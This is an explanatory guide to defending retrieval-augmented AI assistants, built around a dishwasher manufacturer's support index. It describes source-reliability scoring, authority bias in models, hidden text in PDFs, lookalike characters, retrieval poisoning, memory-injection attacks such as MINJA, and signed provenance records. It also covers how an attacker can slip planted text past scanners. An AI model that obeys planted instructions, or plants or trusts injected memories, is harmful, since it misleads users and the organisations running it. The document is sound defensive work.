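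The researchers also scored three real sources, using yes-or-no questions and 20 Google News results for each claim. They estimated the reliability of two politicians at 0.175 and 0.539, compared with 0.165 and 0.606 from fact-checkers' verdicts. For a social media account that shares breaking news, they estimated 0.660, compared with a checked value of 0.738. The method judged 95% and 93% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the account's posts, because few other sources had covered such recent events. A company's internal procedures are harder to assess because there may be no independent source to check them against, a difficulty that Hwang and colleagues acknowledge for specialised topics.

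On one graphics processor, estimating reliability took under five minutes for 5 sources and 14.8 hours for 1,000. If the time kept growing in proportion, scoring each of the dishwasher manufacturer's 50,000 customers as a separate source would take about a month. Each customer would also have only 5.2 passages on average, which is too few for a sound score. The manufacturer would do better to score support tickets as a single source.

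With 1,000 sources, answering a question took 1.82 seconds, compared with 0.32 seconds for ordinary retrieval. To limit this time, RA-RAG goes through the sources from the most reliable to the least and stops once four have given a relevant answer. In a test with 1,000 sources, the model processed 99% less text as a result, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### A weighted vote and the copying problem

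Suppose the manufacturer's manual and some forum users disagree on whether holding the start button clears error 47. Only one of the two possible answers is wrong, so n is 1 in Dong and colleagues' formula, and a source's weight is its log-odds of being right, ln(A / (1 − A)). If the manual is right 90% of the time, it has a weight of ln 9, or 2.197. A forum user who is right 55% of the time has a weight of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.201.

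The table assumes that both answers were equally likely before anyone gave one.

| Forum users against the manual | Weight of the manual's answer | Weight of the forum's answer | Probability that the manual is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, each judging independently | 2.197 | 2.007 | 54.7% |
| 11, each judging independently | 2.197 | 2.207 | 49.7% |
| 11, all repeating one user's post | 2.197 | 0.201 | 88.0% |

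The manual's answer remains more probable when ten users, each a weaker source, contradict it, but an eleventh makes the users' answer more probable. That eleventh user lowers the manual's probability by only five percentage points, but an application that reports only the more probable answer would reverse its advice. When the probabilities are this close, the application should tell the reader that the sources disagree.

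The vote for the forum is valid only if each user tried the button. If all eleven repeated one user's post, their messages count as only one observation, and the manual is 88% likely to be right. An application that counts the messages separately would still add 0.201 eleven times and choose the forum's answer.

The weights also depend on the number of possible answers. With ten possible wrong answers, the formula gives the manual a weight of 4.50 and each forum user 2.50, so two users outvote the manual. RA-RAG's rule has the same effect, giving the manual 9.8 and each user 5.6 when there are twelve sources. This makes sense if the users work independently, because two of them would rarely pick the same wrong answer out of ten. But customers misled by the same confusing display often make the same mistake, and an attacker would deliberately repeat one false answer. The weights for two possible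 answers are safer unless an organisation knows that its sources are independent.

Copying also distorts the scores. Suppose that five sites answer ten test questions. Three of them share one text, which is wrong on four questions, and the other two are always right. When all sites have equal weight, the shared text wins the four disputed questions by three votes to two. The three copies then match the provisional truth on all ten questions and score 1.0, while the two accurate sites score 0.6. Under RA-RAG's rule, each copy now weighs 4 and each accurate site weighs 2, so the copies win the next round by 12 to 4, and the loop settles with the copies scored above the accurate sites.

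Methods for detecting copies existed, but Dong and colleagues described applying them to billions of web sources as an open problem. Hwang and colleagues generated each of their sources independently, so their results don't show how RA-RAG handles copying. *CrEst* (2025) has a related weakness. It scores documents by how well they agree with the others retrieved for the same question, and according to its paper, it can fail when most of those documents are unreliable.

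An organisation with a few dozen sources can deal with copying more easily than a web search company can. It can use the trust map's notes on where writers get their information to count sources with a common origin as one. It can also start the loop from answers that someone has checked. If the manufacturer's engineers had answered the ten questions, the copies would have scored 0.6 and the accurate sites 1.0. Dong and colleagues similarly set starting accuracies from Freebase, a large database of facts, which cut the average squared error of their fact probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the labels for that test, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

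### Putting the score into the ranking

A score can also help to decide which passages reach the model. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each passage's similarity to the question by the weight of its source type:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here q is the question, d is the document, and λ(s) is the weight for source type s. The retriever first finds the 15 most similar documents, then reorders them by the new score and passes on the top five.

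If each passage's similarity is multiplied by a weight of 0.40 for the forum or the highest weight, 0.95, for the manual, a forum passage about error 47 with a similarity of 0.83 scores 0.33. A manual passage with a similarity of 0.74 scores 0.70 and ranks above it. But a manual passage with a similarity of only 0.36 scores 0.34 and also ranks above the forum passage, though it is probably about something else. Weights this far apart can therefore push out the only passage that answers the question. Reordering only the 15 closest documents reduces this risk, but someone who planted 15 texts very similar to the question could fill the whole shortlist.

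When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula on 120 health documents with ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. They counted a document as relevant if it matched the topic, so the increase doesn't show that the retrieved documents were more accurate. In a comparison using four questions, widening the gap between the highest and lowest weights beyond 0.65 didn't raise the share further.

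Ten of the 120 documents were false. The researchers had written them to match the questions and labelled them as user-written or AI-generated. The false documents' average share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. According to the results table, at least one false document remained in the top five for every question. In the CorruptRAG experiments, a single planted passage was often enough to change the answer.

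The formula's test was easy because the false documents were accurately labelled. An attacker who can label a false document as peer-reviewed escapes the penalty, and the researchers found such documents harder to keep out. The weights are useful only if the organisation has proof of where each document came from.

### Sources that a single score describes badly

A score for a whole site can hide one bad page. A site that gets ten of its 1,000 facts wrong scores 0.99, even if all ten errors are on the same page. Scoring every page separately seldom works, because most pages contain too little to judge. In Dong and colleagues' data, 74% of web addresses supplied fewer than five facts. They therefore scored a small page together with similar material, such as all the dates of birth on one site, and used the whole site only if that was still too little. The manufacturer could likewise score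 its manuals separately for error codes and for installation.

Even a well-founded reliability score can suddenly become outdated. Hwang and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over a reliable account can spread many false statements before the next estimate. The source keeps its high weight until then, which gives attackers a reason to target accounts with good records.

Comments on a trusted site need their own tier, because the site's owner did not write them. Dong and colleagues found that forum sites often got low accuracy scores, and cited a Yahoo Answers page that gave Catherine Zeta-Jones's birthplace as New Zealand instead of Wales. If a government website allows comments, a tier based on the web address would give them the same weight as official guidance. The parser therefore has to separate comments from page text, and the indexer has to label each passage by who could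 have written it.

New sources have too short a record to score from raw accuracy alone. If a source has been right three times out of three, its estimated accuracy is 1 and its log-odds weight is infinite. A common correction adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one before dividing, which gives 4/5, or 0.8, and a weight of 1.39. The correction matters less as the record grows. With 90 right answers out of 100, it lowers the estimate only from 0.90 to 0.89.

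A low starting weight can keep a source out of the top five results, which leaves few chances to find out whether it is useful. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried adjusting their weights after each question, based on which documents had been useful. The four source types with the lowest weights, including unknown sources, never reached the top five and so kept their starting weights. An organisation can avoid this by having staff check a sample of a new source's documents instead of waiting for the search to select them.

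A source can also earn a good score by stating trivial facts. Of the 100 high-scoring websites that Dong and colleagues examined, 12 lacked enough non-trivial facts. On one Hindi film site, for example, most of the sampled facts only gave the films' language as Hindi. An attacker could publish hundreds of simple truths to build a good score and then add one false repair instruction. To prevent this, the manufacturer should draw its test questions from subjects where a wrong answer would do harm.

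### How models respond to a source's name

Printing a source label above each passage may not be enough to make a language model weigh the sources properly. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) added credibility labels to the documents in the prompt and found that even ChatGPT had limited sensitivity to them. The paper's remedy was to train models on about 15,000 examples with such labels, which an organisation using someone else's hosted model may be unable to do.

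Publishers' names affect models in ways that the organisation using them did not choose. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different publishers, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular publishers. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank publishers similarly. Telling models to ignore the source was largely ineffective. Most of the models were small, and they were choosing between texts, so the results don't show how often a publisher's name changes a factual answer.

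Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time under its X handle. Models treated two names for the same source alike when the names looked similar, and Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this with lookalike names.

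Models' ratings of whole websites have a similar flaw. *AuthorityBench* (2026) found that, compared with scores based on PageRank, most models rated low-authority sites too high and high-authority sites somewhat too low. Models consistently gave government and university addresses high scores, which the paper describes as accurate even where they differ from PageRank. A model may therefore help to sort the addresses in an index into provisional tiers, but its judgement is weakest on the obscure sites where an organisation most needs help.

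Text from the user is also a source. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built the Authority Bias Detection Dataset from pairs of similar passages that answer the same question differently. They put one passage in the user's message and gave the other to the model as a search result. All six models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, tended to favour the user's passage. In the most extreme case, a false passage misled the models about three times as often when it came from the user as when it came from the search. If a customer pastes a forum post into the question, the post can therefore outweigh the manual, even if the manufacturer has kept forums out of its index.

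Newer models can respond more strongly to a source than to a user. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a one-line note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of them, the note reversed 45–88% of the correct answers. In most models, it had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The exceptions were OLMo-2, which responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which didn't give more wrong answers in either case. These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who tested older models and made the two passages compete within one prompt, whereas Kumar and Chopra tested each kind of endorsement separately.

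Much of the note's effect came from its wording. In all five models for which Kumar and Chopra varied the wording, a hesitant suggestion changed the fewest answers and a suggestion from a "verified" source changed the most. A similar note that endorsed no answer changed at most 2.9% of answers. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) also found that models followed endorsements according to four levels of stated expertise, even on scientific, legal and medical questions with fixed answers. A writer without access to the index's labels can therefore make a false passage more persuasive by describing it as verified.

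Training a model to resist pressure from users may not stop it from following wrong sources. Kumar and Chopra identified one pattern in models' internal activity that appeared when a source endorsed an answer and another that appeared when a user did, then removed each separately. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points, while removing the user pattern cut it by only 11. Removing a related pattern made four of five open models less likely to follow wrong sources, with no detected loss on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The method failed on Gemma 4, and it requires access to a model's internals.

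An application that relies on a hosted model should apply source weights in its own software before the model receives the passages. If it also labels the passages, it should take the labels from its own records and never from the passages themselves, because a forum poster can type "verified" into a post.

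## Checking documents before they enter the index

Source weights work only if each document is labeled correctly, and the application has to settle that label before the document becomes searchable. Admission is the set of checks a file goes through before it is stored in the index. If these checks reject a false passage, it can't reach any reader, whereas later controls have to catch it again for every question it matches. Admission checks can show where a text came from and what it contains, but seldom whether it is true.

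### Seven steps in order

Suppose that a parts supplier emails the dishwasher manufacturer a PDF about a new water pump. The indexer would put the file through these steps:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate the source | Files from unknown senders and lookalike addresses | A dishonest supplier, or an attacker using the supplier's account |
| 2. Parse the file | Damaged files and unsupported formats | Text that the parser adds, drops or reorders |
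| 3. Compare the parsed text with the page | Hidden text and missing footnotes | False statements in plain view |
| 4. Normalise characters | Invisible characters and lookalike letters | Anything written in ordinary characters |
| 5. Scan | Known attack phrases and patterns | False claims in ordinary language |
| 6. Look for copies and contradictions | Repeated texts and conflicts with admitted documents | False claims on subjects that the index doesn't cover |
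| 7. Accept, quarantine or send to a person | Doubtful cases that software can't settle | Errors that the reviewer can't recognise |

The indexer identifies the source first so that it can apply stricter rules to less trusted sources. It compares the text with the page before normalising, because normalising can delete evidence that somebody hid something. It scans the text after normalising, because an invisible character inside a word can stop a scanner from recognising the word.

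Authentication needs its own software because search tools often don't provide it. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG* that FAISS, a widely used library for searching embeddings, doesn't record who owns a document or who may add one. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet*, a software firm's account of what PDFs conceal, suggests checking the identifier that a document management system can stamp into its files. The identifier helps to trace a file, but anyone who has a PDF from that system could copy it, so a digital signature is better evidence of where a file came from.

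### Why the parsed text can differ from the page

A PDF stores the information for drawing a page separately from the information for extracting its text. A viewer draws a letter by using a character code to look up a shape in a font, while a parser extracts the letter by looking up the same code in a different table. The PDF standard doesn't require the two results to match. The separation supports search, copying and screen readers, but it also means that the manufacturer's staff can see one text in a supplier's PDF while the manufacturer's AI assistant receives another.

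Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to produce such a split and grouped them by cause:

| Cause | What a person sees | What a parser may return |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement text attached to the page | SAFE | FRAUD |
| Hidden text | An ordinary page | The same page with extra sentences |
| Drawing order that differs from reading order | A B C D E F, read across two columns | A C E B D F |
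| Missing font information | ABC | CAB |

Filtering out hidden text can address only the second cause. The third can arise without an attacker, because the order of text in a file often reflects how a program generated the file. If a table lists error codes in one column and remedies in another, the parser may return all the codes and then all the remedies. A splitter could then separate a code from its remedy.

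Liu and Ming tested the 25 gaps on 16 sets of PDF-processing software and seven commercial language-model services. Every gap worked on at least one of the 16 sets, and each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 gaps. The result depended mainly on the software that prepared the document, and the same model could receive different text through a company's website and through its programming interface. An organisation therefore has to run test files through its own indexer, and repeat the tests after every parser update, because it can't infer its exposure from the model it uses.

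In an earlier study that covered more formats, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) automated 19 techniques for adding hidden content to Word, HTML and PDF files or disguising the content already there. They tested five popular data loaders, the programs that read files into an index, and the attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. They also reported high success rates on six complete applications, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. The researchers built the scenarios themselves, so the 74.4% doesn't estimate how many documents in circulation are deceptive.

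Their code, the *PhantomText Toolkit*, includes both the attacks and a scanner. According to its documentation, the scanner detects invisible characters, lookalike letters, added accents and reversed text direction. The list does not include zero-size text or transparent text, both of which the toolkit can insert.

Parsers also lose text that people rely on. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a Word manual that states a pressure limit outside the main body. A parser that reads only the body drops the limit, so the model's summary omits it. Word parsers can also drop footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions, which often hold the exceptions to a rule. The paper also reports that two common parsers, markitdown and python-docx, return hidden Word text as ordinary content, so a hidden false certification could enter an assessment of a supplier.

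### Comparing the text with the page

Liu and Ming define two properties that the third step should test. The parsed text is sound if it contains no important claim that contradicts the visible page or is absent from it, as hidden text would be. It is complete if it omits nothing from the page, such as a footnote, that would change the result of the task.

To test soundness, software can turn the page into an image, read the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and look for parsed words that are missing from the result. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool on this principle that works as follows:

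1. Split the document into blocks of text.
2. Look for phrases that resemble a list of ten typical hidden instructions, such as a request for a positive review.
3. For each block with a match, make an image of the area that the block occupies on the page and run OCR on it.
4. Report the suspicious words that the parser returned but the OCR did not.

The tool found the hidden instruction in all 26 test files that Murray made, which used nine hiding methods, and in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions. The second result is less impressive because Murray found many of those documents by searching the web for phrases like those on the tool's list, so the sample favoured instructions the tool would recognise.

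Murray also ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted for a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all false alarms that followed OCR mistakes, two on non-English letters and one on very small print. Each paper took about 68 seconds on a 2021 laptop, so 10,000 papers would take nearly eight days.

The second step of Murray's method leaves a large gap for an index because it looks only for hidden instructions. It would miss a hidden sentence saying that a pump has passed a safety test. The manufacturer should compare all the text in files from outside writers, even though this needs more OCR and will cause more false alarms. It should also check for words on the page that the parser lost. Murray's comparison would also miss text in the wrong order, because it checks only whether words are present.

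A simpler design indexes the OCR text and ignores the text stored in the file. The model then reads what a person would see, apart from OCR errors, but only if the application does this every time. Liu and Ming found a commercial web service that passed hidden text to its model from longer PDFs but not from short ones, apparently because the service switched methods. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) adds that a detector that reads only the embedded text may miss an attack in the page image, and one that relies on OCR may miss content hidden in the file.

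Invisible text is often legitimate, so deleting all of it would remove useful content. OneOffTech notes that scanning software commonly lays a transparent copy of the words over the picture of a page. If the indexer deleted that layer from an old scanned manual, the manual might have no text left. The comparison with OCR handles this case well, because the page shows the same words. However, the comparison would wrongly flag picture descriptions that authors add for blind readers, so the indexer should store those in a separate, labelled field.

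### Cleaning up characters

Documents can also contain misleading characters. An invisible character inside "refund" stops an exact search from finding the word, and a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a" makes a computer treat two names that look identical as different. Normalisation converts such text to a standard form, but each common method also changes legitimate text.

| Method | What it removes | What it breaks |
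|---|---|---|
| Delete zero-width characters | Invisible breaks inside words | Persian spelling, which uses one of these characters within words, and emoji built from several symbols |
| Replace special forms with plain ones (Unicode's NFKC form) | Unusual versions of ordinary letters and digits | "10²" becomes "102", and "1½" becomes "11⁄2" |
| Strip accents | Marks piled on letters to disguise a word | German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already) |
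| Replace lookalike letters with Latin ones | Names that imitate other names | Russian "сор" (litter) becomes the English word "cop" |
| Delete direction controls | Commands that reverse the displayed order of text | Mixed Hebrew and English may display in the wrong order |

The second row matters most to the manufacturer, since a manual's instruction to add 1½ litres of water would reach the model as eleven halves. Deleting a direction control may also not undo the attack. If a writer stored a word backwards and used the control to make it look normal, the word stays backwards in the index.

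The indexer can avoid most of this harm by keeping two copies of each document. It passes the original text to the model and the reader, and uses the normalised copy only for scanning and finding duplicates. The manufacturer can add gentler rules, such as flagging a word that mixes two alphabets instead of rewriting it. That rule needs exceptions, because "μm", the symbol for a micrometre, combines a Greek letter with a Latin one.

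### What scanners miss

Scanners look for signs of an attack in the text, and an attacker who knows the signs can leave them out. Mohanty and colleagues built a three-layer defence whose first layer screens documents on arrival. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions, the whole system cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. However, the screening score depended mostly on whether a passage repeated the expected question word for word.

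The researchers then simulated an attacker who had read the design. They removed the repeated question, added a plausible title and left the false statement unchanged. All 500 documents passed the screen, and the other two layers did not compensate. The attack succeeded 62% of the time against the full system, compared with 56% with no defence. The edits themselves weakened the attack, which had succeeded 79% of the time with the original texts and no defence.

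Fluency filters have a similar weakness. They can catch strings of nonsense but are little use against well-written false text. They measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the assumption that planted text reads oddly. Such filters are commonly scored on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Mohanty and colleagues note that a fluency filter scored only 0.25 and 0.12 on two benchmarks in the PoisonedRAG experiments, because a fluent model had written the planted texts and they read more smoothly than the genuine ones. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* reports scores of at least 0.9 against attacks whose texts differ sharply from ordinary writing.

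### Copies and contradictions

Exact duplicates are easy to find by comparing hashes, short fingerprints of a file's content, but removing them eliminated none of the PoisonedRAG texts because GPT-4 had worded each one differently. It would stop cruder attacks, such as the one on assistants' stored notes in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), which works only if the assistant saves the same text hundreds of times. Finding reworded copies requires comparing their meaning. The indexer should link these copies instead of deleting them, so that later steps can account for the possibility that ten tickets repeat one customer's guess.

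A contradiction check searches the index for the passages closest to each new one and tests whether they agree with it. It would catch a forum post claiming that a new reset procedure has replaced the one in the manual, the kind of text that CorruptRAG plants. But it doesn't show which passage is right, and it would also flag genuine revisions of the manual.

Numbers need to be compared separately from embeddings. Mohanty and colleagues describe research on an insider who changes a published tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The embeddings before and after had a similarity above 0.999, so a check based on embeddings alone would treat the two texts as the same. The high similarity makes the pair easy to find, and ordinary software can then compare the figures. The defence in that research checks each figure against several sources and a calendar of expected updates. The manufacturer could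 similarly hold any changed figure that arrives outside a scheduled manual release.

### Quarantine and review

After these checks, the indexer accepts the document, rejects it or puts it in quarantine, a store that the retriever can't search. The quarantine record should name the check that failed, so that a reviewer knows where to look. The reviewer also needs to see the parsed text beside the rendered page, because someone who opened only the supplier's PDF would see the harmless version and approve it.

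False alarms determine how much work the checks create for reviewers. At Murray's rate of 0.092%, a thousand documents a day would produce about one false alarm, while a rate of 5% would produce 50. Reviewers who face 50 false alarms a day may start approving everything. The manufacturer can apply the strict checks only to files from outside writers and run fewer checks on scheduled releases of its own manual.

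### When the application becomes a writer

Many assistants save notes from conversations, known as memories, and search them later. Others store summaries of their answers for reuse. In both cases the model adds text to the index, and that text can easily skip the checks on new documents because it comes from inside the application. But the model bases this text on whatever it has just processed, including passages written by strangers.

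Saved output also makes one claim look like many. Suppose the assistant answers ten customers from a single forum post and saves ten summaries. An application that treats each summary as coming from a separate forum user would count the post and its summaries as eleven votes for one user's guess, enough to outweigh the manual in the earlier example.

An attacker can plant false text for later retrieval without touching any document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack on agents that save past questions with their own reasoning and reuse them as examples. The attacker only asks questions, which lead the agent to save false reasoning in its records. The attacker gradually shortens the text that prompts this reasoning, so that the saved records look ordinary. Later, a different user's question causes the agent to retrieve one of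 those records.

In the reported tests of MINJA, more than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded across all the agents and datasets, and the attack then changed the outcome more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) argues that these tests largely used "idealized or controlled settings". The figures are therefore better evidence that the attack is possible than that it would work as often against a heavily used assistant.

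A later benchmark, *MemPoison* (July 2026), tested ten agents and found that planted memories moved the answer towards the attacker's target 55–67% of the time. Cleaning the memories reduced this to 27%, ranging from 8% at the easiest of three difficulty levels to 37% at the hardest. Memories that came from tools or other agents did more harm than those from the user's own messages. An unrelated paper with the same short name, *MemPoison* (May 2026), showed that carefully written false memories can survive the steps in which an assistant selects and rewrites what to keep, so rewriting cannot be relied on to remove them.

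Companies already try to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) examined links to assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts for this purpose, from 31 companies. Typically, clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a website opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

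Microsoft did not report how many of these attempts succeeded. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier. A prompt that works can override the organisation's own weighting of sources, because the assistant's memory then lists the website as authoritative without recording that this description came from the website itself. Microsoft adds that the assistant may then also trust comments that strangers leave on the site.

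In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Faizan of the security company Forcepoint proposes checking an assistant's memories before storing them. In a hypothetical example, hidden text on a travel page tells an assistant to remember a fake emergency booking service. A month later, the assistant gives the fake service's details to a user whose flight has been cancelled. The proposed check gives each new memory risk points: 30 for wording such as "from now on", 30 for an unfamiliar contact, 40 for contradicting an existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as bank details. Memories with high scores are quarantined or held until the user confirms them.

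Forcepoint presents this as a concept and did not measure how well it works. The short program published with it uses simpler rules and shows how such scores can block harmless memories. It adds 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed the memory and another 25 if the memory contains a word such as "support" or "contact", then refuses to use any memory that scores 50 or more. An unconfirmed note that a customer prefers to contact support by email would score 50 and be refused.

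### Rules for admitting new text

The account that answers questions should not have write access to the index. When the model produces a summary worth keeping, a separate program with its own account should place it in the admission queue, where it goes through the same checks as a supplier's file. An instruction hidden in a retrieved passage then can't add text to the index directly. The application should also isolate each user's memories from those of other users, as the MINJA paper recommends. This prevents one user from planting a record for another, but a link can still plant a memory in the account of the person who clicks it.

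Saving fewer memories also helps limit attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that letting agents save and retrieve memories freely makes them better at long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. A support assistant that mostly answers single questions may need few memories.

New writers' text should wait before it becomes searchable, perhaps for two weeks. In that time, a forum's moderators may delete a planted post, or other customers may correct an honest mistake. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* argues that delays and freezes defeat attacks that must plant text in time for a particular user's question. The paper then presents an attack that works without knowledge of the question, which a delay would not stop. A patient attacker can also open an account early and wait. The delay also keeps out a customer's genuine fix for a new fault just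 when others need it, so support staff should be able to release a post after testing the fix.

A person should confirm any new or changed payment detail, security setting or emergency contact, whatever the source's score. If a supplier's PDF gives a new bank account, staff should call a number already on file, not one printed in the PDF. Before an assistant saves a memory, the confirmation should show the user the exact text and its source. A user who clicked a button for a summary could then see that the website had also submitted text to be saved in the assistant's memory.

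Text that the model writes should inherit its label from the least trusted input:

label(new text) = lowest of label(input 1), …, label(input n)

If the assistant summarises a manual with a weight of 0.95 and a forum post with a weight of 0.40, the summary gets the lower weight, 0.40. An average would give 0.675, and a summary of that summary and the manual would rise to 0.81, so the forum's claim would gain weight each time the model summarised it with the manual again. In a long conversation, however, using the lowest weight means that one forum post lowers the weight of everything the assistant saves afterwards, even notes based on the manual. Writing a separate note for each source limits this effect. A weight should rise only when a member of staff has checked the text.

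## Proving that a retrieved passage is the one that was admitted

Admission checks give each passage a source label and a weight, but the retriever may not return it until months later. In the meantime, an administrator could edit the text in the database, or a faulty program could copy one passage's label onto another. The indexer can make such changes detectable by storing a signed provenance record with each passage.

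### What the record contains

For a passage from the dishwasher manual about error 47, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the organisation needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and index identifiers | Passage 12 of the manual, support index | To tie the record to one place in one index |
| Source address | The manual's location in the document system | To find the original |
| Data owner | Service documentation department | To know who can correct the text |
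| Writer | A staff writer's account | To find other texts by the same writer |
| Times | Published 3 March, admitted 4 March | To tell versions apart |
| Parser version | 4.2 | To find every passage that a faulty parser produced |
| Embedding model and version | The model's exact name | To avoid comparing embeddings from different models |
| Content hash | Hash of the passage's text | To detect a change in the text |
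| Embedding hash | Hash of the list of numbers | To detect a change in the embedding |
| Labels | Manual tier, weight 0.95, open to all readers | To apply the right weight and permissions |
| Key name and signature | The indexer's key for March | To check all the fields above |

The signature has to cover the labels as well as the text. Otherwise someone with access to the database could move a forum post into the manual tier, raising its weight from 0.40 to 0.95 without changing its text.

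In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz store a signed entry for every passage and index the entries by source and content hash. If staff discover that a supplier's account was compromised, they can look up every passage that came from it.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, so a program can detect a change by hashing the text again and comparing the hashes. An ordinary checksum would be too weak for this. For example, one that only added up the digits would give 7 for both "25 days of paid leave" and "52 days of paid leave". With SHA-256, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

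A hash stored beside the passage gives little protection by itself, because anyone who can edit the passage can also replace the hash. To solve this, the indexer can add a digital signature, which it computes from the record using a private key that it keeps secret. Any program with the matching public key can check the signature, but making a valid one for an edited record requires the private key.

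The indexer does the first three steps at admission, and the application does the rest when a question comes in:

1. Hash the passage's text and its embedding, and fill in the other fields of the record.
2. Arrange the record in a fixed format and sign it.
3. Send the passage, the embedding and the signed record to the index host.
4. Find the public key that the record names, and check the signature.
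5. Hash the text that the host returned, and compare the result with the hash in the record.
6. Check that the record names this passage, this index and the expected embedding model.
7. If any check fails, leave the passage out of the prompt, alert staff, and quarantine the passage until the indexer has processed the original again.

The application should get its public keys from the indexer. A host that supplied the keys could sign altered passages with its own key, and they would pass every check. For the same reason, the host must not have access to the private key.

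The fixed format in step 2 matters because a single extra space would change the record's hash. VectorPin, a signing format published in *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026), sorts the fields, removes spaces between them and omits empty fields. It also puts accented letters into one standard form before hashing, since "é" can be stored as one character or two. This conversion leaves "10²" unchanged, while a stronger one would turn it into "102".

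### Text that changes after the check

A passage can pass all these checks and still change before it reaches the model. The application may cache recent search results, or a program may rewrite passages to fit the prompt. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) measured how answers get worse when an attacker alters the text at this point.

The test system searched 19,597 evidence sentences from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, together with ten passages that Fasolino wrote. It passed the top three to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was told to answer only from those passages. The attack then used simple rules to swap a name, change a number or insert a negation. The 37 distinct questions produced 1,911 answers, including the control runs. In the table, "correct answers lost" is the share of answers that were right with genuine passages but not after the attack.

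| Passages altered, out of 3 | Runs | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating the false detail | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

One altered passage therefore reduced the system's correct answers by more than a third, even with two genuine passages beside it. The model often declined to answer instead of repeating the false detail, but an operator can't treat a refusal as a reliable sign of an altered passage, because the model also declined all 147 times when Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages. In 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail, the model also declined to commit.

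The model had already learned many of the facts. It answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages, compared with 77.6% with the genuine ones, although the run without passages needed a different instruction. This knowledge did not protect it when it was instructed to rely on the passages. Fasolino did not test facts that the model lacked, such as a manufacturer's reset procedure.

These percentages are rough. The rules could alter a passage only if it contained something to change, so the rows cover different mixes of questions. The 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. Fasolino also withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper, in which a programming error had put one altered passage into a baseline meant to have none.

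The defence is to repeat step 5 in the program that assembles the prompt, after the last step that could change the text. The exceptions are shortening and translation, which the same program should do after the check.

### One signature for a million passages

A signature on a single passage stays valid after the passage goes out of date. Suppose a software update changes the reset procedure for error 47 and the indexer replaces the old passage. If the host later restores a backup from before the update, it will return the old procedure with a valid signature.

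The indexer can prevent this by signing the whole index at once, using a tree of hashes called a Merkle tree. For an index of four passages, A to D, it works like this:

1. The indexer hashes each passage's record, which gives four hashes: a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a and b and hashes the result to get ab. It does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab and cd and hashes them to get the root, then signs the root with the date.

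To prove that passage B belongs to this index, the host sends the record for B with the hashes a and cd. The application checks the text and the embedding against the record and computes b itself. It combines b with a to get ab, then ab with cd to get a root, and compares that root with the signed one. If anyone has changed B, the two roots differ.

Each additional hash in a proof doubles the number of passages the tree can cover. Twenty hashes cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 passages, so a proof for an index of 1 million passages needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An index of 100 million passages needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

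Proofs for several passages share hashes. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the tree covers twelve records. The proof for one record takes four hashes, and a joint proof for seven of them also takes four.

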